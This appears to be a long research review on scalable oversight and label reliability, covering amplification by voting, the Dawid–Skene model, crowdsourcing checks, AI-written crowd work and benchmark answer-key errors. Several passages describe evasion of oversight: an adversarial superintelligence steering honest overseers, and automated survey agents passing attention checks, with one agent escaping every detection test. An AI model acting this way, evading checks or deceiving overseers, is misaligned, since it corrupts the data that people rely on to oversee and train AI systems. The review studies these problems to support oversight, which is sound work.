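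Approval voting helps only if the agents can recognise good answers they wouldn't have given themselves. The example is the reverse of human computing, where correct answers matched and mistakes usually differed. Judging research plans could be the worst case, because good plans take many forms but most judges could find the same flawed plan attractive.

Longer tasks make agreement harder still. Suppose three good agents each have a different plan for a research project. If they choose one agent's first step, the other two may not understand the plan well enough to continue it, so the group depends on that agent. To avoid this, the agents would need to develop a shared plan that any of them could carry out.

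Christiano also assumed that the agents have roughly equal abilities. Two honest humans can't be expected to outvote a malicious superintelligence that can persuade either of them. Even if they could block its worst proposals, it might steer them towards one of their own that had a flaw they couldn't see. If each agent has a small probability ε of being adversarial, the chance that at least one of three is adversarial is about 3ε, so a group whose adversarial members are much cleverer than the others could be less reliable than a single agent.

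Deliberation also takes time. An agent with one day to answer a question might spend half of it explaining and criticising proposals, leaving less time to work out its own answer. Reliability amplification therefore makes agents less capable. Christiano hoped that developers could combine it with ordinary amplification, which makes agents more capable but less reliable, to produce agents that are both more capable and more reliable. He considered this plausible but far from certain.

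Christiano's model also treats ε as roughly the same for every question. If most copies of an agent fail on a particular question, voting makes failure more likely, as it does for Condorcet's jury when each member is right less than half the time. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, security amplification.

### Learning from an overseer who sometimes fails

Training a model on many judgments might correct some errors, much as a majority vote would. Suppose an overseer answers a certain kind of question correctly 95% of the time and makes random mistakes otherwise. A model that learns her most common answer could be right nearly every time.

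Richard Möhn tested this idea with funding from Christiano. He wanted to know when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate if the overseer sometimes fails, and whether developers need a separate step to improve reliability. He ran small experiments on easy tasks, and in one encouraging result the trained model became more reliable than the overseer it learned from. He said his other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own mistakes. He left alignment research in 2020 with the project unfinished.

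Möhn's result is weak evidence about human overseers because their failures are less likely to be random. If an overseer usually mistakes a correlation for a causal effect, her most common answer to questions about causes will be wrong. A model that learns from her may then make the mistake every time, even when she would have noticed it.

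## How crowdsourcing turns unreliable answers into labels

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is one of the main online marketplaces where people can buy thousands of human judgments. A requester divides a job into small tasks, offers a few cents for each and chooses how many workers should do the same task. Workers choose their tasks and answer through a web form. The requester then combines their answers into labels, which often become the ground truth for training or testing an AI system.

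Requesters usually don't know who is answering or how much care they take, so they add checks. The simplest is to have several workers label each item and take a vote. Many requesters also mix in questions whose answers they already know, and drop workers who get too many of them wrong. Attention checks, such as "How many sections does the article have?", catch workers who never looked at the article, but not those who read it and misunderstood it. Requesters can also pay some workers to review what others have done.

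### Words that scanning software couldn't read

One of the largest early systems combined votes from unpaid workers with known answers. Many websites ask visitors to type a distorted word to prove that they are human. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) described a version that showed each visitor two words. The system already had the answer to one of them, the control word. The other came from a scanned book or newspaper, and software had failed to read it reliably. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, the system counted the other answer as a vote.

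Each person's reading of a word counted as one vote, and each of two scanning programs' readings counted as half a vote. A reading needed 2.5 votes to win, so two people who agreed with one of the programs were enough. About 68% of the words needed only two people. When the first three people agreed on a reading that neither program had produced, the word became a control word, used to test later visitors. Some of the test's answers therefore came from earlier visitors. If the first three people misread a smudged letter in the same way, a later visitor who read the word correctly would fail the test.

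The researchers tested the system on 50 *New York Times* articles published between 1860 and 1970. It got 216 of 24,080 words wrong, an accuracy of 99.1%, while an ordinary scanning program got 3,976 wrong. Two professionals had transcribed the same articles to provide the correct text, and their version originally contained 189 errors. The researchers found these by re-examining every word on which a transcript and the professionals' text differed, so they would have missed any error that both shared.

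Most of the remaining mistakes happened before anyone voted. The scanning programs sometimes split words in the wrong place or skipped them, and voting can't restore a word that nobody saw. Amplification has the same weakness if the person dividing up a question leaves out an important sub-question.

### How many non-experts match an expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested MTurk workers on five language tasks that already had expert labels and took more judgment than typing a printed word. They bought ten answers for every item, 21,690 labels in all, for $25.82.

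In one task, non-expert workers rated 100 news headlines for anger, fear, joy and other emotions. The researchers measured how closely each person's ratings followed the average ratings of a group of experts. A single expert had an average correlation of 0.60 with the other experts, and the averaged ratings of four workers reached 0.61. This is the source of the often-quoted result that four non-experts equal one expert. But matching an expert took only two workers for anger and nine for surprise, and even ten weren't enough for fear. For surprise, an expert was also a low standard to match, because the experts' own correlation with one another was only 0.46.

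In another task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another. The majority vote of ten workers matched the expert label on 89.7% of the pairs, while experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% in earlier studies. Workers also read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the head of the United States or the head of another country. Their vote differed from the expert label only once, by nine to one, on a passage where the Egyptian president had been wrongly labeled as the head of a company.

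That error was found because the workers disagreed with it. Otherwise, Snow and colleagues measured agreement with experts, so their results can't reveal mistakes that experts and workers share.

The researchers improved on simple voting by using some expert-labelled items to measure each worker's reliability. In its simplest form, the method gives a worker who is right with probability a a vote of weight

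log(a / (1 − a)).

A worker who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 95% worker can outvote three 70% workers. A worker who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of their answer is usually right. A fuller version of this weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence pairs and 3.4 points on a task about the order of events.

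### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Expert labels are expensive, and for some questions none exist. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. They considered medical records, where several observers might record different answers for the same patient. Requesters later adopted the method for crowd work.

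The Dawid–Skene model gives every item one true label, which is hidden. It also gives every worker a table of probabilities, showing how often that worker gives each answer for each true label. For yes-or-no questions the table could look like this:

| | Worker says yes | Worker says no |
|---|---|---|
| The true label is yes | 95% | 5% |
| The true label is no | 40% | 60% |

This worker says yes too easily, so a yes from her is weak evidence and a no is strong evidence. A worker who says yes to everything would have 100% in both rows of the first column, and his answers would provide no evidence.

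If the tables were known, finding the labels would be easy. Let p be the share of items whose true label is yes. The odds that a particular item's label is yes are

p/(1 − p) × the product, over all workers, of P(answer given | yes) / P(answer given | no).

If the labels were known, the tables would be just as easy to fill in by counting. Since neither is known, the algorithm alternates between them:

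1. It takes provisional labels, such as the majority answers.
2. It counts how often each worker's answers match those labels, which gives a first version of every table and of p.
3. It uses the tables to calculate the probability that each item's label is yes.
4. It fills in the tables again from these probabilities. An item that is 80% likely to be a yes counts as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

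Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each check the same 100 claims from a research report. All three agree on 47 claims. Ann disagrees with the other two on 11, Ben on 21 and Cara on 21. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that half the claims are true and that each worker is equally likely to err on true and false ones. Each table then reduces to a single number, the worker's accuracy. (*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls this the one-coin model.)

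Taking the majority answers as correct, Ann is wrong only on the 11 claims where the others outvoted her, so her accuracy is 89%. Ben and Cara each score 79%. Now consider a claim on which Ann disagrees with both of them. Either she is right and both of them are wrong, or the reverse, so the odds that she is right are

(0.89/0.11) × (0.21/0.79)² ≈ 0.57,

which is a probability of 36%. Those 11 claims no longer count fully against her. The algorithm treats each one as 36% of a correct answer for Ann and 64% of one for Ben and for Cara, makes similar adjustments to the other claims, and recalculates everyone's accuracy.

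| | Ann's accuracy | Ben's and Cara's accuracy | Chance that Ann is right when both disagree with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote as the starting point | 89.0% | 79.0% | 36% |
| After one update | 88.0% | 74.6% | 46% |
| After two updates | 88.3% | 73.2% | 50% |
| After three updates | 88.8% | 72.7% | 53% |
| Final values | 95.0% | 70.0% | 78% |

Ben's and Cara's estimated accuracy falls relative to Ann's because they disagree with each other so often. Ann agrees with each of them on 68 claims, while they agree with each other on only 58, and the best explanation is that she is usually right and they make separate mistakes. By the end, the algorithm gives every claim Ann's label. If the model's assumptions hold, about 95 of its labels are right, compared with 89 for the majority vote. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and the estimates here take dozens of rounds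 to settle.

The model would fit the answers equally well if every label were reversed, with Ann right 5% of the time and the others 30%. Programmers avoid this result by choosing starting values that assume workers are mostly right. The version of the algorithm printed in *SkillAggregation* (2024), for example, starts each worker's accuracies at random values between 50% and 100%.

The full tables can also require too much data. With ten possible labels, each worker's table has 90 numbers to estimate, but in Snow and colleagues' task with sentence pairs, many workers did only the minimum of 20 items. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, treating chance patterns in the data as real habits of the workers. Simpler tables overfit less, but they can't describe a worker who says yes too easily.

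### When most workers share a mistake

The Dawid–Skene model treats workers' errors as independent given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and describes the model as a simplification that has nevertheless proved very useful. The model handles carelessness well because careless workers rarely make mistakes on the same items. But the algorithm estimates workers' reliability from how much they agree with each other, so shared mistakes make them seem more reliable.

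Suppose Ben and Cara now make no careless errors, but they both mistake a correlation for a causal effect on the same 20 of the 100 claims. Ann doesn't have this habit, but she makes random errors on 10% of claims. Ben and Cara agree on all 100. Ann disagrees with them on about 26, and she is right on about 18 of those and wrong on about 8.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy that the model estimates |
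|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 74% |
| Ben | 80% | 100% |
| Cara | 80% | 100% |

The model fits these answers perfectly and gives all 100 labels a probability of 100%, although 20 are wrong. A majority vote would produce the same wrong labels, but a requester who trusts the model's estimates will also think the labels are certain, and may drop Ann, the best of the three workers. As with Condorcet's juries, hiring more workers with the same habit wouldn't help.

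Known-answer questions could expose the problem. If a fifth of them involved the same confusion, Ben and Cara would get about 80% right and Ann 90%. However, someone has to think of including such questions and get the answers right, and a requester trained in the same field as Ben and Cara might do neither.

The model also can't represent a question with two defensible answers. Suppose 70 workers call a report sound only if every claim in it is right, and 30 call it sound if its conclusion holds. The model will treat the 30 as error-prone, even though they are applying a different standard. Collecting more labels won't resolve the disagreement.

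### Find, fix, verify

Votes and error tables suit questions with a few possible answers. The quality of open-ended work is harder to control because two good answers may have nothing in common. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, a word processor that sent paragraphs to MTurk workers for shortening or proofreading. They estimated from dozens of experiments that about 30% of the results of open-ended tasks were poor.

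Some workers did as little as possible, and one corrected only a single letter in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, and one replaced an adjective with ten alternatives in a row. Workers proofreading an essay on the novel *Of Mice and Men* shortened the novel's title to *Of Mice* or changed the text to call the book a movie.

Bernstein and colleagues divided each job into three stages, which they called Find-Fix-Verify. When the job is to shorten a paragraph, up to ten workers first mark passages that they think could be shorter, and the software keeps any passage that at least 20% of them chose. Three to five others then rewrite each passage. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the passage. Finally, three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Dividing the job this way stops lazy workers from fixing only the easiest problem, because someone else decides what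 needs fixing.

Find-Fix-Verify is probably the closest that crowdsourcing has come to oversight by decomposition. As in amplification, people break up a task that none of them would do reliably alone, and others combine the pieces. It is also labour-intensive, as shortening a 272-word blog post by about a sixth took 158 workers.

In the proofreading test, the crowd caught 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29 of them. Microsoft Word's grammar checker found only 15 of the errors, and the two together found 82%. The crowd did this well even though 28 of the 62 corrections workers suggested were ungrammatical. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that workers are much better at verifying than at writing.

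Their results for shortening text support this less well. Of 126 suggested cuts and rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. Reviewers removed 19 of these but missed the other 18, and they also removed 15 good suggestions. They therefore misjudged 33 of the 126, or 26%, which is hardly better than the 29% error rate of the people who wrote the suggestions. Reviewing lowered the share of bad suggestions only from 29% to about 20%. One likely reason is that reviewers in the proofreading task needed to pick one good correction from several, while those reviewing shortened text had to judge every suggestion separately.

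Splitting the work also introduced errors. In a technical text, two people shortened different parts of the same passage. One cut a phrase in parentheses and the other cut the main phrase it belonged to. Neither could have predicted the other's cut, and the two didn't fit together. In other cases, workers voted to delete words but had no chance to repair the sentences, which left the wrong capital letters or punctuation.

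The first of these failures is more worrying for scalable oversight, because each cut could look fine alone. Reviewers who judge one passage at a time can't see a conflict between two passages. The same could happen with a research report if one judge accepts its definition of poverty, another accepts its statistics, and neither notices that the statistics use a different definition. Somebody has to check that the parts are consistent, and that person needs to understand more of the report than any of the other judges.

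A shared lack of knowledge also caused problems. The workers didn't know that GUI stands for "graphical user interface", so nobody could tell that one writer had meant the plural, "GUIs", and adding reviewers from the same pool wouldn't have helped.

### Workers who ask an AI model

The methods above assume that each worker uses their own judgment. That became doubtful soon after ChatGPT appeared. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers in June 2023 to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before such tools existed. They estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries, depending on how strict the test was. The sample was small and the task was tempting to do with AI, so the figure doesn't apply to crowd work in general.

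The following month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers. About a third of 168 workers who were given no instructions on AI seemed to use it. In a second study of 720 workers, asking them directly not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image to prevent copying reduced the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was not a reliable check. Of 31 whose behaviour gave them away, for example by finishing impossibly fast, only 11 admitted it.

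The summaries that seemed to come from AI were better in one way, keeping 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for human summaries. But they were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the human summaries. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) likewise describe AI-assisted answers in general as less varied and as following the dominant patterns in the models' training data.

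Workers' use of AI may be an improvement for a requester who only wants good summaries, but it removes the reason for hiring several people when the requester wants independent judgments. If Ben and Cara paste every claim into the same AI model and copy its verdicts, they will agree on nearly everything. The Dawid–Skene model will then estimate that they are almost perfectly accurate, however often the AI model is wrong, and that Ann is less accurate because her own judgments differ from theirs.

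Even a moderate rate of AI use can decide many votes. Suppose three randomly chosen workers label each item, and those who use AI all copy the same model. The model's answer becomes the majority answer whenever two or more of the three copy it. This happens on about 1% of items if 6% of workers copy the model, 22% if 30% do, and 37% if 41% do. Using different models would only partly reduce the problem, since leading models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

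Known-answer questions don't show whether a person made the judgment, because they measure only the accuracy of the answers. A worker who copies from a capable AI model will pass, and should if accuracy on similar questions is all that matters. These checks also give little protection against the model's errors on harder questions for which the requester has no answer key.

### Respondents who aren't people

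Some workers may now leave the whole task to software. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an automated respondent that completes surveys while keeping a consistent invented identity. Attention checks were a reasonable defence against bored people, but this respondent passed standard ones in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first digits of π, it typed 17 every time.

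Westwood showed that such software can pass the tests but did not measure how many people use it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that critics conflate people who get help from AI, software that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and software that runs accounts on a platform by itself. Running accounts autonomously is much harder, because platforms track identities, devices and behaviour over time. Two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, which has an interest in the matter. Prolific also funded a study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk.

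The best measurements so far come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person, and kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. One checked for typing that was unnaturally fast or evenly timed, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. They then surveyed people on seven platforms.

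| Respondents | Share failing at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

These shares aren't exact counts of AI agents. A person who looks up answers and pastes them in can fail, while someone who reads an AI model's answer and types it out may pass. Still, the Prolific-funded study and the independent one both found that MTurk was by far the worst platform and that Prolific had few automated respondents. MTurk, where much crowdsourcing research took place, announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

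Automated answers can bias results in one direction. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After the researchers removed responses that failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

One agent in the study escaped detection entirely. Its designer knew all the tests and could practise on them. The agent cost $6.23 to run per survey, while each survey paid only $1, and it took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight for people. The researchers reasonably conclude that nobody would run it to earn money. That is less reassuring when the labels are used to train or test an AI system, because someone who wanted to influence the system might be willing to pay, and running costs could fall.

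Separate accounts may not be separate judges even when no software is involved. Snow and colleagues noted in 2008 that MTurk could guarantee different accounts but not different people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, people have since bought and sold MTurk worker IDs on Facebook, and many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

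How much this matters depends on what the label is for. If the task is to read a scanned word, it makes little difference who or what reads it, as long as the answer is right. It matters more when the label is supposed to record what people think or have experienced. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an AI agent can answer a survey about shampoo fluently and at length without ever having used any. It also matters when developers hire people to find an AI system's mistakes, because people who consult the same system or a similar one will tend to approve the mistakes that the system can't recognise.

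## Expert-checked data and questions on which people keep disagreeing

When a question is too hard for crowd workers, developers pay specialists to write or check the answer. Auditors who recheck these answers still dispute many of them. Some of the disputed answers are wrong, and careful rechecking can correct them. Others belong to questions with two defensible answers, and careful people will keep disagreeing on these however much checking is done. Audits often count both kinds as label errors.

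### Labels in older test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they had a model predict each example's label without having trained on that example. Where the model confidently predicted a different label, they asked five MTurk workers to review the example, though for the two largest sets with many flagged labels they checked only a sample. The workers said whether the given label, the model's label, both or neither applied. The researchers counted an error whenever fewer than three of the five chose the given label.

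By this count, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. The true share could be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the model didn't flag. But the workers didn't agree on a correction for many of these "errors".

| What the workers said | ImageNet (photographs) | IMDB (film reviews) |
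|---|---|---|
| A majority chose the model's label | 1,428 | 173 |
| A majority said both labels applied | 597 | – |
| A majority said neither applied | 293 | – |
| No majority | 598 | 552 |
| Total counted as errors | 2,916 | 725 |

Fewer than half of the ImageNet cases had a wrong label and an agreed replacement. In 597 photographs the given label was right but incomplete, as "desk" would be for a picture of a desk with a computer on it. On the film reviews, three quarters of the cases had no majority. Each label came from the reviewer's star rating, so there is a correct answer, but the text alone may not reveal it.

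Northcutt and colleagues also found that larger models reproduced the systematic errors in the labels more closely. On wrongly labelled examples, they matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. A more capable system trained on human answers may therefore be better at learning the mistakes in them.

### Specialists who checked other specialists

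GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023, contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to look up, and other specialists in the same field chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. Skilled people from other fields did so 34% of the time, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Discounting clear mistakes that the answering specialists recognised afterwards raises their figure to 74%. In the remaining quarter or so of cases, the answering specialist may have been wrong without realising it, the writer may have been wrong, or the question may have had two good answers.

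Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), organized by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is a harder set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the questions were checked. A question could go to human reviewers only if leading AI models had failed it. This rule makes the set hard, but it also makes questions with wrong reference answers more likely to get through than sound ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, and the models solve 80% of the sound questions but never match a wrong answer. Then 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones get through, and the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. The reviewers were unlikely to catch every faulty question, because the organizers didn't expect them to verify each solution in full.

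The organizers later had students from top American universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised the types of question that caused trouble, and repeated the exercise on 200 more. Organizers, question writers and students discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The final estimate was that experts disputed 15.4% of the answers.

Biology and chemistry show how much such a figure depends on the rules for rechecking. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that the research company FutureHouse had used human reviewers and AI tools to compare HLE's answers in these subjects with published research, and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading. The organizers then ran their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. The rate was 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question,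 and 18% with several reviewers and a reply from the question's writer. So on about seven questions in 100, at least one reviewer objected to an answer that the full process kept. Some objections were mistaken, because occasionally only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. But the writers had prizes and credit at stake, so their replies weren't neutral.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams of specialists separately proposed corrections for those that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. (Some of these had a sound answer and needed only a better explanation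 or clearer notation.) The other 689 remained uncertain.

Among the questions that didn't pass unchanged, the reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers wrong and 60% right, and left few undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they judged fewer than 30% right and left roughly two thirds to three quarters undecided. These undecided shares partly reflect the review procedure, so they are weak evidence that scholars outside mathematics disagree more. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in five fields where they thought answers could be settled, and put questions from the other fields in the uncertain set. Physics was one of the five, but "uncertain" also covers questions for which the team lacked the right specialist.

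One of the revisers' corrections may be a difference of interpretation. A common way to speed up a large language model is to have a small model draft text, which the large model then accepts or rejects. The question asked how often the large model should accept the draft if both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips round numbers differently during drafting and checking. The revisers changed it to always, which is right in theory, but an engineer asked about real hardware could defend the original answer.

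The corrections raised GPT-5.2's score from 14% to 52% on questions with revised wording or answers. This is consistent with the old answers being wrong, but AI models also helped with the revisions, which weakens this evidence. If the experts relied on the models' answers, scores would have risen even where those answers were mistaken.

### Answer keys in mathematics

Answer keys contain errors even in mathematics, where answers should be easiest to settle. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looked for errors in the keys to several statistics exams by rechecking every multiple-choice question on which at most one AI model matched the key. It found two wrong answers in the key to a 28-question high school exam and none in the keys to two other exams. This method would miss a wrong answer in the key if more than one model also gave it.

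*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that wrong answers in the key for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappeared in later benchmarks built from it.

Specialists may also disagree about which problems are fit to use. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a set of mathematics problems from wireless engineering, five experts screened the candidates and 77.4% got through. The experts' agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was only 0.164. Kappa compares the observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ expected by chance:

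κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

If each expert accepted 77.4% of problems at random, two of them would agree 65% of the time. A kappa of 0.164 means that they agreed about 71% of the time, only slightly more often. But they were deciding whether to include a problem, and people can disagree about that while agreeing about the mathematics.

### Tests that reject working programs

Software benchmarks are marked by a computer, but they still depend on people to write the tests. In SWE-bench, an AI model receives a description of a fault in a real program and writes a fix, which has to pass hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

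OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the full set. One test required a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so it failed any working fix that used another name. A reviewer who had already seen the official solution could easily overlook this, because the name would look natural to them.

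OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks from 731. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Five engineers per task judged 249 broken, and could consult the AI analysis after forming their own view. The engineers' reasons overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. A commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, who had audited the whole set, estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This category is narrower than "broken", which also includes tasks whose tests let bad fixes through.

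Such tests are common. *TestJack* (2026) re-examined solutions that had passed and refuted 7.6% of them on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used a stricter method to audit 2,265 coding tasks. AI models from two families looked for faulty tests, but a reported fault counted only if the models could write an alternative fix and show, by running it, that the tests rejected it. Running the fix establishes how the tests behave, but not whether the fix is a reasonable answer to the request. The researchers left that judgment to the models.

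### How to tell a split from noise

Suppose five people read "Three people are waiting at a bus stop" and must say whether it follows that the three are going to take a bus. Three say yes and two say no. The two may have been careless, or they may have used a stricter definition of "follows".

Asking more people helps separate these explanations. If a question had a clear answer and each person had a 10% chance of getting it wrong by accident, at least two of five people would get it wrong about 8% of the time, so a large dataset would contain many such splits. Among 100 people, about 10 would get it wrong, and the chance of 40 doing so is practically zero. A 60–40 split among 100 people therefore isn't the result of random carelessness on a clear question.

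Persistent disagreement could mean that everyone is unsure or that there are two camps. Ratings on a scale can show the difference. If people rate how likely it is that three people will take a bus, from 0 to 100, general uncertainty gives one broad peak near the middle, and two firm camps give a peak near each end. But two camps can also produce a single peak. When their ratings form bell curves of equal size and spread, two peaks appear only if the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 20, camps centred on 35 and 65 would produce only one peak.

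Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) applied this idea to about 500 sentence pairs, with 50 ratings for each. They tested whether a single bell curve or a mixture of several better predicted held-out ratings. About a fifth of the pairs had a substantial second group of ratings. The disagreements persisted when they collected more ratings or gave people more context. For ChaosNLI (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, and people still disagreed on many of them. The AI models of the time did almost perfectly on items where people agreed, but barely beat guessing on those with the most disagreement.

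A stable split doesn't prove that both answers are defensible. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, while others correctly say 5. Adding annotators would only make the split clearer. But people who said 10 cents will usually change their answer after seeing the sum, whereas in the bus stop example, someone with a stricter idea of "follows" hasn't made a mistake. Counting answers can't reveal this difference, so researchers also need to know people's reasons and, ideally, whether they change their minds after hearing the other side's.

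### Keep the split or rewrite the question

Researchers call lasting differences of this kind human label variation, and they deal with it in two main ways. They either treat the distribution of answers as the ground truth, which the Dawid–Skene model doesn't allow, or rewrite the question until people agree.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from HLE and found 16 with a wrong or physically impossible reference answer. Another question left the solver to choose a maximum number of cycles for Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a metal part to the number of times the part can bear it before breaking. The reference answer assumed 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice.

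Suppose the question asks what stress the part can withstand for that many cycles. Under the law, stress is proportional to Nᵇ, where N is the number of cycles. If b is −0.1, the answer for 10⁷ cycles is about 21% lower than for 10⁶. If 60 of 100 engineers assume 10⁷ and 40 assume 10⁶, a model does best under the first approach by giving the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. This no longer penalises a sound calculation, but the model is now predicting what engineers assume rather than what the metal can withstand, and a panel from another industry might split 30–70. The probabilities are also little use to someone who has to approve the part. Averaging the two stresses would be worse, since neither convention supports the result.

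Adding "assume 10⁷ cycles" to the question works much better, because everyone who calculates correctly will agree and the question still tests the same physics. Asking either what must be true or what a reader would normally assume can fix the bus stop question too.

Rewriting a question to remove ambiguity works less well when the ambiguous question is the one that needs an answer. People who disagree about which of two transit designs is better might agree on which costs less per passenger, but a city that wanted to know which is better would still have no answer. Rewriting can also be hard. In the audit of coding tasks, the researchers tried to repair faulty tasks, mostly by adding the missing requirement to the description. Only 184 of 588 attempts passed the audit again without giving away the solution.

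*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* suggests that items with no stable best answer shouldn't be used to rank models but may still be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples. That seems right if people's choices vary from item to item, but a convention that most annotators share won't average out.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can now hand most of the checking to a computer. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for any referee to read, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. According to KIberblick's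 *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), nobody had yet understood the proof.

The communities answered four questions: whether the formal statement is really the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether each step of the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several independently written programs checked the steps. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code, so an AI system from the same company was involved in both the proof and the checking. This matters little, because the proof checkers are ordinary programs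 that anyone can rerun.

A computer can't check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2. If someone forgot to exclude those zeros, the statement would be false and nobody could prove it, so the mistake would probably be noticed. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose it covered only the remaining zeros with an imaginary part between 0 and 14. There are none, because the first has an imaginary part of about 14.13, so the statement would be true and easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, even though it wouldn't help settle the actual hypothesis.

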